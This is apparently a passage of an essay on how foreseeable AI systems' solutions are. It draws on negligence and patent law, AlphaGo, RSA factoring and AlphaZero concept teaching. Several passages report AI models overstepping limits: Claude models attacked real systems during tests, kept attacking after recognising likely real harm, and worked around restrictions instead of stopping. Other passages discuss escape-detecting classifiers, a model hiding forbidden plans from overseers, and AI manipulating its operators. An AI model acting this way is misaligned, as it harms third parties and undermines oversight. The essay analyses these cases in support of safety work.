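Even a small project can have several sets of designers. Researchers at the University of Freiburg evolved a program to play the Atari game Q\*bert, and it exploited two bugs. In one, the program repeatedly lured an enemy into jumping off the platform with it, earning points without losing a life. People already knew about this bug, so an expert on the game could have listed it. In the other, the program finished the first level in a particular way, and the game then failed to advance and awarded points almost without limit. The best score rose from around 24,000 to nearly a million. Even the game's original developers, who had worked on a different version, had not known about this bug. Anyone experienced in digital evolution could have predicted that the program would find a bug that gives points, though nobody could have listed the exact steps.

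Thousands of people help build a large AI system today, including those who choose its training data, set its rewards and design its tests. If a solution counts as expected when any one of them has written it down, very little will be unexpected, because a forgotten message from one engineer is enough. Requiring all of them to have written it down would make almost everything unexpected. For questions of safety, a solution should count as expected if it appears in something that the people who choose the safeguards wrote or had read.

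Some of those people may work for another organisation. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems. All four happened during tests of hacking ability that the same outside partner had built. Claude's instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration connected the tests to the open internet. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) attributes this to a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the partner.

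The testers expected Claude to attack computer systems, since that was the exercise, but not that the systems would be real. Anthropic notes that the models kept to the exercises they had been given, and in some cases tried to stop. But the mistake about the setting does not fully explain the attacks. When the company edited one transcript to make the setting look more obviously real, Claude Mythos 5 kept attacking, even though it acknowledged that real harm was now more likely.

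Checking a system's behavior against a list of expected solutions also requires someone to find out what the system did. One of the four incidents happened in January 2026, but Anthropic didn't find it until August because its first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, had left out the set that contained it. The company then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found no other cases as serious.

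### Unintended but not always unexpected

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, deliberately provided an internet connection in tests that asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the intended scope of the test in nine of 43 runs, and its actions affected real people and organisations. Anyone who has seen these results should list this behaviour as a possibility before the next series of tests, even if nobody had listed it before the first run. The institute no longer allows internet access by default in these tests.

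Milder cases arose outside tests of hacking. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) describes Claude running commands on a server through a software flaw, submitting a sensitive form on a real website, and getting around limits on data and on its own tools. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. The company judged that the cases it had found had minimal real-world impact and were much less severe than the earlier cybersecurity incidents. According to PyTorchKR's Korean-language summary (2026), most of them involved what Anthropic calls persistence, in which Claude could not finish a task as given and worked around the restriction instead of stopping.

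Developers can expect behaviour they do not intend. Anthropic had described this general type of behaviour months before the October report. In February, NDTV reported that the company's document on the risks of Claude Opus 4.6 described the model sending unauthorised emails and taking risky actions without permission. Anthropic also monitored an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, for "restriction circumvention". *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a summary of the company's findings on that model, gives the rate as less than 0.01 percent of its responses. A rate just under that would produce nearly a hundred cases in a million responses. Someone who knew the figure could expect further cases without knowing which website they would involve or what form they would take.

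This contrasts sharply with Bringsjord's remark to Vice that engineers "know exactly what to expect" from their systems. Developers now put some of their expectations in writing. Anthropic's February *Risk Report* (2026) has a section headed "Prior expectations", which covers experience with earlier models and the incentives that training creates. Such documents also leave out some faults on purpose. Anthropic's *2025 pilot risk report* (2025) covers sabotage, meaning actions by a model that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. It excludes faults such as flattering users or writing code that passes a test without solving the problem. The absence of such a fault from the report does not show that Anthropic failed to think of it.

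These expectations matter because designers choose the safeguards, and a general description of a problem may not be enough to prompt one. According to PyTorchKR's summary, Anthropic had been counting cases of restriction circumvention for months, but it switched off live internet access for all its internal evaluations only with the October report. In an article on how AI agents misbehave, Anthropic argues that concrete cases, such as an agent altering records or hiding a code change, help developers measure similar failures and build safeguards against them.

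The company also thinks it might have avoided some of the October cases if the instructions had stated which actions and networks were off limits. But someone has to think of an action before they can forbid it by name, and people give AI systems ambiguous tasks every day. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes another safeguard, which needs less foresight. An automatic classifier watches for a model that aggressively probes its test environment, tries to escape from it, or unexpectedly gains internet access. The classifier then blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. Its builders had to foresee that a model might try to escape, but they did not have to list every way it might do so.

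## What experts in the field could have predicted

A solution is foreseeable to experts if competent people in the field would probably have listed it when asked, before anyone had seen it. A developer that suspects its own staff have missed something can ask outside experts. Usually nobody asked, so the evidence is indirect and comes from what experts had published, what they had tried, and how they answered similar questions.

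Anyone who makes such a claim also has to choose between the typical expert, the best expert and the whole field pooling its answers. Suppose a field has 100 specialists. Ninety-nine of them each have a 1 percent chance of listing some trick (F = 0.01), and the best one, who once worked on a similar problem, has a 90 percent chance (F = 0.9). If all 100 answer independently and pool their lists, F is about 0.96. Without the best one, it is about 0.63. A company that consults five specialists picked at random will miss the trick about nine times in ten.

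If 100 specialists pool their ideas and each writes down ten, somebody may have to sift through a thousand. The best expert is also hard to identify in advance. After almost any surprise, a search through the field will turn up someone who would have guessed it, but that does not help a developer who had no reason to consult that person beforehand.

Courts and legislatures have had to choose between these assessors for a long time, and their choices depend on what the law is for.

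### The reasonable person in negligence

Under negligence law, people who cause harm generally have to pay for it only if they failed to take reasonable care. The *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, an influential summary of American law, lists the main factors as the foreseeable likelihood of harm, its foreseeable severity and the burden of preventing it. Courts judge these from the viewpoint of an imaginary, reasonably careful person in the defendant's position. Defendants with unusual knowledge or skill have to use it. Courts compare professionals with competent members of their profession, and do not require every defendant to match the best expert.

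What experts could have predicted depends on the date, as the English case *Roe v Minister of Health* (1954) shows. In 1947, a spinal anaesthetic left two hospital patients paralysed. The hospital had stored the glass ampoules of anaesthetic in phenol, a disinfectant, and the trial judge found that phenol had seeped in through cracks too fine to see. A textbook warned of this danger in 1951. Lord Justice Denning refused to look at "the 1947 accident with 1954 spectacles", and the patients lost because a competent anaesthetist in 1947 would not have thought of the danger from invisible cracks.

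Judges also have to choose how specifically to describe an event when they decide whether it was foreseeable. In *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963), Post Office workers in Edinburgh left a manhole open, with paraffin lamps around it. An eight-year-old boy knocked a lamp into the hole, and the vapour exploded and burned him severely. The House of Lords accepted that nobody could have foreseen the explosion but still held the Post Office liable, because anyone could foresee that a child might burn himself on a paraffin lamp.

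A year later, the Court of Appeal reached the opposite result in *Doughty v Turner*. A cover slipped into a vat of molten chemicals, and an unknown chemical reaction made the liquid erupt over a worker. A splash was foreseeable, but the judges treated an eruption as a different kind of accident. Both victims were burned by something that everyone knew could burn them, so it is hard to say why "burns" was the right description in one case and too broad in the other. A developer who argues that nobody could have foreseen an AI system's exact steps would do badly under the reasoning in *Hughes* and better under the reasoning in *Doughty*.

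### Ordinary skill in patent law

A patent gives an inventor a temporary monopoly, which would be a waste if others would soon have invented the same thing. Section 103 of the US Patent Act therefore bars patents on anything that "would have been obvious before the effective filing date" to "a person having ordinary skill in the art" (the relevant field). An earlier version, which still governs older patents, uses the time of the invention instead. Under Section 103, how someone made an invention does not count against its patentability. Obviousness, like F, depends on the assessor rather than on how hard the inventor worked.

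In *Graham v. John Deere* (1966), a dispute about a clamp that let a plough flex when it hit stones, the Supreme Court told judges to establish what the field already knew, how the invention differs from it, and how skilled an ordinary worker in the field is. Judges may also consider whether the invention sold well, met a long-felt need, or succeeded where others had failed. Failure by others is good evidence about foreseeability, because if skilled people spent years looking for a solution and did not find it, F was probably low, however predictable the solution seems afterwards. The Court nevertheless held that the clamp was obvious.

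Patent law presumes that the person of ordinary skill knows all the relevant earlier work, which no real expert does. A court in 1966 pictured this person in a workshop with every earlier document hanging on the walls. This hypothetical person therefore has the whole field's knowledge but a typical member's ingenuity.

The issue in *KSR v. Teleflex* (2007), a case about an adjustable car pedal with an electronic sensor, was how much ingenuity to expect of the skilled person. The appeals court that handles patents had required a specific teaching, suggestion or motivation to combine known parts before finding the combination obvious. The Supreme Court rejected this as too rigid, found the pedal obvious, and described the skilled person as one of "ordinary creativity, not an automaton". *A Realistic Approach to the Obviousness of Inventions* interprets the decision as a test of whether that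 person "would likely think to make the patented invention", which is very close to a test of whether the person would have listed it.

In *The Devil in the Details*, Dzeguze criticises the decision as an unwarranted reinterpretation of the phrase "person having ordinary skill". Whether or not he is right about the law, giving this imaginary person a little creativity makes many more inventions obvious. The legal scholar Mandel complains that the Supreme Court issued eight decisions on nonobviousness without defining the standard, which in terms of F means that it never set the threshold t. In *Taking the U.S. Patent Office Criteria Seriously*, Simonton (2012) borrowed the test for an early version of his creativity formula, in which an idea has no surprise if existing expertise produced all of it.

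Examiners at the European Patent Office ask whether a skilled person *would* have arrived at an invention, and they do not reject it merely because that person *could* have. This distinction is also useful outside patent law, because it separates what is foreseeable from what is closer to conceivable. When people say that "anyone could have seen it coming" after an AI system does something unexpected, they often have evidence only that it was conceivable.

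### The most advanced knowledge available

European product liability law sets a much higher standard, because it is meant to compensate people injured by a defective product even if its maker was careful. A manufacturer has a defence if nobody could have discovered the defect at the time. The EU's 2024 product liability directive, which explicitly covers software, applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. Its test is the "objective state of scientific and technical knowledge", which according to its preamble means the most advanced knowledge accessible, whatever the company itself knew. Unlike the 1985 directive it replaces, the new directive also covers the period after sale during which the manufacturer still controls the product, such as through software updates.

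The test depends heavily on what counts as accessible. In a 1997 case about the older directive, Advocate General Giuseppe Tesauro, who advised the European Court of Justice, compared a study in an international English-language journal with similar research that a scholar in Manchuria published in Chinese in a local journal. He thought it unreasonable to expect a European manufacturer to know about the Chinese study. But he also thought that a single expert's warning, even one that most of the field rejected, could make a risk foreseeable. The court agreed that the knowledge must have been accessible. Tesauro's view was roughly that foreseeability should be judged by the pooled knowledge of the whole field, excluding whatever an outsider could not reasonably have found.

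The EU's AI Act is less clear about who the assessor is. It defines "reasonably foreseeable misuse" as use outside a system's intended purpose that "may result from reasonably foreseeable human behaviour or interaction with other systems", including other AI systems, but it does not specify to whom the behaviour must be foreseeable. Providers of high-risk systems make the first judgement because they have to assess these risks, but the word "reasonably" suggests that a provider cannot avoid responsibility for a risk by failing to consider it. The Act also requires providers to take account of the "generally acknowledged state of the art", which is a lower standard than the most advanced knowledge accessible. The most natural reading is that the assessor is a competent provider who keeps up with the field.

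That definition concerns foreseeing what people and other systems will do with an AI system. If a system does its intended job by a harmful method that nobody had in mind, nobody has misused it. That case falls under a separate duty to identify "known and reasonably foreseeable risks" from intended use, and the Act again does not specify who judges what is foreseeable.

### When the experts have AI

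Ryan Abbott's *Everything Is Obvious* (2019) argues that AI will change patent law's person of ordinary skill. The more creative and better informed that person is, the more inventions are obvious. Researchers increasingly use machines that can invent. Abbott argues that once this is standard practice, the skilled person should be someone who uses such a machine, and later perhaps the machine itself. He notes that a machine can consider "the entire universe of prior art" and can also innovate, which the law has not traditionally expected of the skilled person. He argues that as machines improve, the standard will rise until innovative work in general is obvious, and patents in their present form will end. Perritt (2026) discusses the same threat from today's generative AI.

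The argument is persuasive about the direction of change, but how far it goes depends on what else the machine produces. If a machine proposes 10,000 designs and the invention is one of them, a researcher who cannot tell which one works still has most of the work to do. Abbott suggests asking whether standard machines could reproduce an invention with sufficient ease, which helps if "ease" includes identifying the design that works. A fair test would also need a machine trained only on material from before the filing date, since a newer one might have the patent in its training data.

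The same reasoning applies to experts who use AI to predict what another AI system will do. An American case from 1932, *The T.J. Hooper*, suggests that the law may one day require them to use it. Two tugs without working radio receivers lost their coal barges in a gale that radio forecasts had warned of. The owners argued that few tugs carried receivers, but Judge Learned Hand held them liable, writing that "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting a new device. If asking an AI model for failure modes becomes as cheap as a radio was then, a developer who never asks will have trouble claiming that a failure was unforeseeable.

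AI assistance does not necessarily make AI systems more foreseeable, because the systems being assessed are improving too. Experts whose assistant is a generation behind the system they are assessing may miss the solutions that only the newer system can find. They should get a better list of possible solutions by asking the system itself, provided it is honest. But a system that intended to do something its overseers would forbid would have a reason to leave it out.

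### What one in 10,000 means for Move 37

People often argue that no expert could have foreseen AlphaGo's Move 37, citing AlphaGo's estimate of how likely a human was to play it. Envisioning's *Move 37* gives that estimate as roughly one in 10,000. David Silver, who led the AlphaGo research, reported the figure after the game. AlphaGo had placed a stone diagonally against one of Lee Sedol's, on the fifth line from the edge. Players had learned to avoid this early in a game because it lets the opponent build secure territory along the fourth line.

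The estimate comes from AlphaGo's policy network, which DeepMind first trained on about 30 million positions from games between strong players on an internet server. The network learned to predict the human player's next move by giving every legal move a probability, and its first choice matched the human's about 57 percent of the time. Most of those players were amateurs, so the estimate applies to players like them and does not directly describe a professional of Lee's level. Checking the network's accuracy on moves this rare would also take a very large number of games.

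AlphaGo did not treat the figure as a verdict on the move. In the design DeepMind published, the program explores moves by playing out continuations, and it favours moves with high estimated value plus a bonus for moves it has rarely tried. The bonus for each move is proportional to

P / (1 + N)

where P is the policy network's probability and N is how often the search has already tried the move. Compare Move 37, with P = 0.0001, to a conventional move with P = 0.3. At the start, the conventional move's bonus is 3,000 times larger. After the search has tried it about 3,000 times, the two bonuses are equal, and from then on Move 37 has the larger one. Bailey, in *Was AlphaGo's Move 37 Inevitable?*, notes that the network's probability matters less and less as visits accumulate, but also that the search might never have tried the move at all. AlphaGo itself therefore began with Move 37 near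 the bottom of its list.

Choosing a move is also much rarer than listing it. A professional might consider a dozen moves and play one, so F for Move 37 could be far above one in 10,000 even for a typical player. Pooling players would raise F further. If 10,000 players each had an independent one-in-10,000 chance of choosing the move, the chance that at least one would choose it is about 63 percent. Real players are less independent, since they all learned the same advice about the fifth line, but there are also many more than 10,000 of them.

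The number also doesn't show whether experts could have seen the move's merit. A player might think of the move, see what it gains in the centre, and reject it anyway. In the fourth game of the match, AlphaGo also put the odds of Lee's 78th move at about one in 10,000. Lee found that move with the clock running, and it turned the game and led to AlphaGo's only loss. So the best experts can find a move with a probability this low and understand why it works.

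Nobody showed professionals the position beforehand and asked for their candidate moves, so it is still unknown whether they would have found Move 37. Their surprise suggests that few would have listed it. Today's professionals train with programs stronger than AlphaGo, and many would probably list it, which is the change in the skilled person that Abbott describes.

### The RSA records

RSA is a widely used encryption method that relies on a large public number whose two prime factors are secret. Anyone who can find the factors can read the messages. In 1991, the company RSA published a list of such numbers as a challenge. *RSA-250 Factored* (Schneier, 2020) records that researchers factored the 829-bit RSA-250 in 2020, using the equivalent of about 2,700 years of computing on a single processor core. The public record stood until September 2026, when it was broken twice in 16 days. Eric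 Lu of the AI company Cognition factored an 862-bit number with the help of the company's Devin agents, and Stephen Weis of Anthropic then used Claude to factor an 896-bit number. *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (Ivezic, 2026) describes both.

A specialist could easily have named the method, the number field sieve. Its basic idea also works on small numbers. To factor 91, we look for two squares that leave the same remainder when divided by 91. The square of 10 is 100, which leaves 9, the square of 3. So 91 divides 10² − 3², which is (10 − 3) × (10 + 3), or 7 × 13. Nobody would find such a pair by luck for a number with hundreds of digits, so the sieve collects billions of partial relations, and a huge calculation then determines which of them to multiply together to get squares on both sides.

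According to kjfriedo, in *Bolo faktorizované RSA-260, k novému rekordu pomohli GPU a AI agenti*, Lu used this known algorithm and heavily optimised CADO-NFS, the open-source program that had factored RSA-250. Lu stressed that this was not a new mathematical attack. The Devin agents helped to write and speed up GPU code, tune the settings and organise the computation. Sieving produced about 13.85 billion relations, 8.3 billion of them distinct, and the final calculation used a table with about 656 million rows. *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?* (Eisele, 2026) likewise describes Weis using Claude to adapt existing factoring software for GPUs, in a run that took ten days and about 30 GPU-years.

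Even the use of GPUs had a recent precedent. In July 2026, Paderborn University's *cuda-mpqs* team factored a 512-bit challenge number with a different sieve that ran entirely on GPUs. Someone outside the field would have been much worse at predicting the method. The day after Lu posted the result, before he had explained it, Hall (2026) presumed in *What's the tech behind this new record-setting crypto crack?* that Lu had tried random primes until one divided evenly. There are more than 10¹²⁷ primes of the right length, so this would never have worked.

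Experts could also have predicted that someone would eventually factor the number. Emmanuel Thomé, who had worked on RSA-250, told Hall that the next number should take about three times as much computation and was "certainly feasible", though "not exactly low-hanging fruit". He said this after the announcement, but the estimate follows from how the algorithm's computation is known to grow.

The cost would have been harder to predict. Lu estimated the whole job at about 4,900 GPU-days, worth about $414,000, and estimated that sieving had become about ten times cheaper than the best publicly known practice. An expert who budgeted from published figures would have badly overestimated the cost of that stage. Weis concluded that many organisations with large GPU fleets could now break 1024-bit keys. An expert who names the method but overestimates the cost tenfold gives false comfort to someone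 still using such a key, so a useful description of the solution has to include its cost.

In November, AI agents from Google DeepMind went beyond adapting software. *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that the agents, working with cryptographers, found cheaper ways to forge signatures made with 1024-bit keys and to factor the keys themselves. Keys of 2048 bits and above remain secure. It is much less clear that other cryptographers would have listed these attacks. They could easily have foreseen that somebody would look for cheaper attacks on an ageing standard, but they may not have foreseen the attacks themselves.

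### The enzyme dispute

Experts disagreed more sharply about a discovery that Anthropic announced the same September. The company said that about 950 Claude agents had searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found a new enzyme system resembling CRISPR, the bacterial defence system that biologists have adapted for editing genes. Nobody yet knew what the new system did. According to *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (Hunt, 2026), Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, then said the discovery was "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work by the team there.

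A typical molecular biologist almost certainly could not have foreseen the finding. Most would have listed the general method, though, since researchers found CRISPR itself by noticing odd patterns in DNA sequences. If Mestre is right, the Copenhagen team could have described the finding before Claude's search began, and a poll of the whole field would have turned it up if the team was willing to reveal unpublished results. By Tesauro's standard, the finding was not accessible knowledge, because a manufacturer can't look up what nobody has published. American patent law would normally ignore unpublished results too, since the skilled person knows only what is available to the public.

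Two groups reaching the same result can also be evidence that it was within reach. American courts sometimes treat near-simultaneous inventions as a sign that an invention took only ordinary skill. But that inference requires the groups to have worked independently, and whether they did is part of the dispute here. The Copenhagen team had shared its research with Claude. According to The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic's artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026), Anthropic replied that it does not train Claude on users' conversations and that its biology team cannot see them. Mestre did not allege deliberate copying, and thought it more likely that people had guided the agents' search more than Anthropic suggested.

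If the agents worked alone, the coincidence suggests that a capable searcher, human or machine, would probably find this system eventually. If an expert told them where to look, that expert had foreseen part of the solution, and the discovery is weaker evidence of what AI can find that experts can't.

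## What any human could in principle conceive

When no expert would have listed a solution, people often make the much stronger claim that no human could have thought of it.

A solution is conceivable if at least one human could form the idea and see why it might work. Most adults could not follow a research paper in algebraic geometry, but a few specialists can, so its ideas are conceivable. Someone who says that humans cannot understand an AI's plan may mean that nobody can, or only that the person on duty can't. The second is already true of many plans that people write. For questions of safety, the definition should count only people who are alive and available to check the plan.

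Time matters just as much, and people who disagree about what humans can conceive often have different amounts of it in mind. Alpöge's attempt at a readable version of the Riemann proof ran past 250,000 pages. At five minutes a page, a mathematician reading eight hours every day would need more than seven years to get that far. Perhaps they would then see why the proof works, which would make it conceivable in principle. It would still not be conceivable within a year, and a team that has to approve an AI's plan by Friday has far less time than that.

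### Why writing a design down is not enough

If "conceivable" is to exclude anything, conceiving a design must require seeing why it might work, as well as being able to write it down. Otherwise, anyone could conceive any design that fits on paper. With an alphabet of 30 symbols, there are 30¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 10¹⁴⁷⁷, possible descriptions 1,000 characters long. Someone typing at random would eventually produce all of them, including every working blueprint of that length, but also vastly more blueprints for machines that do nothing. They would have no idea which ones to keep.

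That requirement still has a loophole, because a patient clerk with unlimited paper could in principle carry out by hand every step of a program that analyzes a machine, without seeing the explanation in those pages. One way to test whether the clerk understands the machine is to ask which changes would stop it working, and to require an answer without running the program again. A time limit also helps. At one step per second, a billion steps take almost 32 years, and today's AI models perform billions of arithmetic operations for each word they write.

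### The air conditioner

Yudkowsky calls an agent *cognitively uncontainable* if people cannot hold all its possible strategies in their minds. An agent smarter than people will usually be uncontainable, for the same reason that Deep Blue's programmers could not predict its moves. An agent is *strongly* uncontainable if it also knows facts that people lack and can use them to form strategies that people would not recognise in advance as successful. Yudkowsky describes these as options that people "didn't imagine, couldn't invent, and wouldn't understand" if they glimpsed them beforehand.

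His example is a householder from about a thousand years ago looking at a sketch of an air conditioner. The machine moves a fluid around a sealed loop. A compressor squeezes the vapour, which makes it hot, and the vapour gives up heat outdoors and turns to liquid. The liquid then passes through a narrow opening into a low-pressure pipe, where it boils below room temperature and absorbs heat from the indoor air.

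The householder knows that wet skin feels cold in the wind, so they might not find it strange that evaporation cools things. But they do not know that a liquid boils at a lower temperature when the pressure drops, or that electricity can turn a motor. If they were shown the exact blueprint, they would see a loop of pipe and a box of wound wire, but no reason for the air to come out cold. If they were told that the compressor gets hot, they might well expect the machine to warm the house. A householder who drew the blueprint by accident would throw it away, because they would not recognize it as a design for a cooling machine.

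Someone with only tenth-century knowledge could not conceive of an air conditioner. Apprentice technicians learn how one works today, although their brains are no better than a tenth-century householder's. A strategy can therefore be unrecognisable in advance and still be conceivable to someone who has been taught the relevant knowledge.

Item 36 of "AGI Ruin" applies the example to the human mind. Yudkowsky moves the householder to the thirteenth century and calls the air conditioner "magic" to that person, because its design exploits laws of physics they do not know. He thinks people also understand human brains very poorly, citing optical illusions, hypnosis, psychosis, mania and the afterimages of strong stimuli. He argues that if a superintelligence tried to manipulate its operators, they should expect to lose to a strategy whose success they could not explain even if they saw it. He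 concludes that sealing an AI off from everyone but its operators can only work for relatively weak systems.

The examples support part of this argument. They show that people can experience an effect on their own minds long before anyone can explain it, but not that some sequence of words would make a careful guard open a door. Afterimages are harmless, and nobody knows how to induce psychosis reliably by text. An operator can also guard against manipulation without conceiving the method, by listing "it talks me into something, I don't know how" as a risk and limiting what the AI may say. But stricter limits make the AI less useful, which is the tradeoff in item 5.

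### Will there be more air conditioners?

No agent is strongly uncontainable in every domain. In noughts and crosses, for example, a good move can be explained without unknown physics. But for most practical problems people had in the tenth century, modern science's best solution would have baffled them. To rule out the same happening to us, we would need a reason to think that ours is the first generation to know the true laws of the universe. Human psychology is another reason for doubt, because it is complicated and only partly understood, and the weaknesses already found in it were often surprising.

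However, people know some domains well enough to rule things out, such as making gold from lead with ordinary chemical reagents. A more speculative argument for limits uses the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why we see no sign of aliens in such a large and old universe. If unknown physics allowed travel faster than light to places nobody had visited before, the absence of visitors would be even harder to explain. Their absence is therefore weak evidence that even the most capable possible agents cannot travel this way. But the argument only applies to abilities whose effects would be visible across a galaxy. A civilisation could have many technologies as puzzling to us as an air conditioner would have been to people centuries ago, without anyone on Earth noticing.

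The comparison with the tenth century gives good reason to expect an AI to use facts that people do not have. It gives very little evidence that human brains could not understand the AI's solutions, because everyone in the comparison was human, and a person could learn whatever the householder lacked. To conclude that no human could *ever* see why the solutions work, we would need evidence that people lack some capacity, as a chimpanzee lacks the capacity to understand an air conditioner however much it is taught.

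### McGinn and Deutsch

Philosophers have long disputed whether humans have limits like the chimpanzee's. McGinn argued that they do in *Can We Solve the Mind—Body Problem?* (1989). He calls a type of mind *cognitively closed* to a property or theory if minds of that type cannot form the concepts needed to grasp it. Monkeys presumably cannot grasp the property of being an electron, and armadillos cannot solve problems in elementary arithmetic. McGinn sees no reason why human minds should be an exception.

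McGinn's main example is consciousness. He thinks some natural property of the brain explains it, and that the link is no more miraculous than the one between the liver and bile. But people form their concepts of consciousness by introspection and their concepts of the brain by perception, and he argues that neither leads to the property that connects the two. A mind that cannot grasp that property may still notice the problem, so it remains baffled by something that has an ordinary explanation.

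A safety argument that relied on McGinn would need what he calls relative closure, where some minds can solve a problem and others can't. If no possible mind could solve it, an AI couldn't either. McGinn also writes that our descendants will still be stumped, however large their frontal lobes become, as long as they form their concepts the way we do. An AI that learned most of its concepts from human writing might therefore share the writers' limits. McGinn considers people good at the science of physical things, and at explaining actions by beliefs and desires. Someone could agree with all of this and still think that every feasible plan for destroying the world's GPUs is one a human could in principle conceive.

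Vlerick and Boudry (2017), in *Psychological Closure Does Not Entail Cognitive Closure*, argue that McGinn conflates two meanings of "understanding": having a true theory of something and feeling that the theory makes sense. In quantum mechanics, a particle can be in a superposition of two locations. This may never feel intelligible to anyone, but physicists use the equations to describe the particle's behaviour accurately. Vlerick and Boudry say McGinn's evidence, that attempts to explain consciousness leave people bewildered, bears only on the feeling. They do not claim to have shown that humans can conceive every true theory.

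Their distinction also clarifies the phrase "seeing why it might work" in the definition of "conceivable". Someone meets this condition if they can derive the result from a theory they have good reason to trust. Requiring an intuitive grasp would make much of working physics inconceivable to the people who invented it. Deriving a result from a trusted theory is still much more than the clerk can do, since the clerk follows steps without knowing what they are about.

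The Oxford physicist David Deutsch holds nearly the opposite of McGinn's view. According to Nautilus, he argues in *The Beginning of Infinity* that humans have a tremendous power to construct explanations that conform to objective truths about nature. Christian Transhumanist Association's *Ep 35*, a summary of an interview with him, says that "There is nothing in the universe we cannot understand" and that people and a superintelligent AI do not differ categorically. On the Dwarkesh Podcast, the host opened by asking Deutsch why he expects AIs to be "no more fundamentally intelligent than humans".

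Deutsch argues from the universality of computation in an essay on the Oxford Martin School's website. He writes that a computer can in principle emulate, in arbitrarily fine detail, anything the laws of physics require an object to do. Some computers are faster or have more memory, but no other kind of computer can do things that this kind can't. He thinks the same is true of explaining. A mind that can create explanations at all can in time reach any explanation, so there is only one kind of explainer, which includes humans.

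The step from computing to explaining is the doubtful one. A universal computer in the mathematical sense has unlimited memory and can run any program, whereas people forget things and cannot wipe their brains and load new programs. Pencil and paper make up for poor memory, but they do not make a clerk who follows a program understand it, and Deutsch's claim requires understanding. The claim also depends on what counts as a human achievement. A review on Fourmilab describes the human mind as able to explain everything either by persistence or by building tools, and its list of tools ends with our "intellectually transcendent" descendants. If a superintelligence counts as one of our tools, then humanity can explain whatever the superintelligence explains, even if no person understands the explanation.

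On McGinn's view, there may be solutions that an overseer could not understand however much teaching they received. The overseer would then have to judge them by their results or rely on another system's opinion. If Deutsch is right, every solution that has an explanation is conceivable, and the overseer needs time and a good teacher. Neither view limits how long the learning may take. On Deutsch's account, a person could understand an explanation that takes thirty years to learn, but an overseer who has to decide within days could no more use it than one that nobody could learn.

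Finding a teacher is also a problem. The householder could learn about boiling and pressure from any visitor from the twentieth century. But when an AI has worked out something that nobody else knows, the AI may be the only teacher, and people wanted to understand its plan because they were unsure whether to trust it. One alternative is to extract the knowledge from the system without asking it to explain anything.

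### Teaching grandmasters what AlphaZero knows

The chess study by Schut and colleagues tried this. In the journal version, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, define a concept as a unit of knowledge that corresponds to a direction in the network's internal activity. To find one, they took a line of play that AlphaZero preferred and compared it with inferior lines from the same search. Let z⁺ be the list of numbers inside the network at some point in the preferred line, and z⁻ the list at the same point in a worse one. They looked for a vector v that satisfies

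v · z⁺ ≥ v · z⁻

at every step, while keeping the sum of the absolute values of v's entries as small as possible. That leaves most entries at zero, so v picks out something fairly specific that the good line has more of. For plans that work by avoiding something, they reversed the inequality.

Many of the vectors the researchers found were useless, already familiar to people, or relevant to only one position, so they tried to teach each concept to an earlier version of AlphaZero that seldom chose the stronger version's move in the example positions. Their method of selecting this student removed 97.6 percent of the candidates. They then tested whether the patterns in AlphaZero's own games reproduced a concept better than the patterns in human games did, and dropped 27.1 percent of the remaining candidates. Out of 1,000 candidates, about 17 would pass both steps.

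The four grandmasters were in the top 0.004 percent of internationally ranked players, and all had held world championship titles. Each studied three or four concepts that the others did not, with four puzzles per concept before the lesson and about four new ones after it. Nobody named the concepts or described them in words, so the players had only AlphaZero's moves and calculations to learn from.

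The players improved from solving 13 of 52 puzzles to solving 24 of 51. Their scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed level on three and fell on two. The paper reports an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12. That standard error looks too small, because the usual formula gives at least 0.3 for this pattern of changes and a net gain of 11 puzzles. The gain is still unlikely to be due to chance alone, but the evidence is weaker than the paper suggests.

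The bishop move to g5 that one grandmaster called "clever" is an example of these concepts. The bishop provokes the black pawn to h6, then retreats to the square the grandmaster had chosen. Several moves later AlphaZero, playing White, gives up its queen for a knight and a bishop, which is nine points of material for six by the usual count. White stands better if the pawn is on h6 but is lost otherwise. Chess players already knew about provoking weaknesses and sacrificing queens, but they had not seen this combination in a position where ordinary principles favour simply developing the bishop.

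So the players were missing much less than the householder was. They knew all the rules and nearly all the ideas, but needed to learn that some ideas applied where they would not have looked. The result is encouraging about gaps of that size, but it offers little evidence about solutions that depend on an unknown science.

Four people is a tiny sample for estimating how well grandmasters learn, and the researchers call the study a proof of concept. The sample size matters less for conceivability, because the definition needs only one human who succeeds. A matching move does not prove that the player saw the reason for it, though the players' written comments suggest that they often did. The players may also have learned to look for odd moves in general. The researchers raise this possibility, but think players at this level are less prone to it because they look for unobvious ideas anyway.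 A comparison group would have helped. The researchers compared the concept lessons with training on random positions when they taught the earlier version of AlphaZero, but they made no such comparison for the grandmasters.

The study does not show that people could learn everything AlphaZero knows, because the researchers taught only concepts that had already passed the test with another network. The two concepts on which scores fell also don't prove that there is anything people could not learn, because each had only one student, who saw a handful of examples and had limited time.

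Other research has looked for human concepts inside chess programs. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* reports that many were detectable in the network, even though it was trained without human games. A mind that learns without human teachers may therefore form many of the same concepts. Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, studied a different program that plays at grandmaster level. They could detect concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85 percent accuracy in its early layers. In the deeper layers, which drive its strong play, accuracy fell to between 50 and 65 percent, compared with 50 percent for guessing if half the positions contain the concept.

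Lomasov and colleagues call the deeper representations "alien", but failing to find six familiar ideas in a layer does not show that its contents are beyond human understanding. The layer might hold an unfamiliar idea that a grandmaster could learn in an afternoon. To find out, someone would have to extract the idea and try to teach it.

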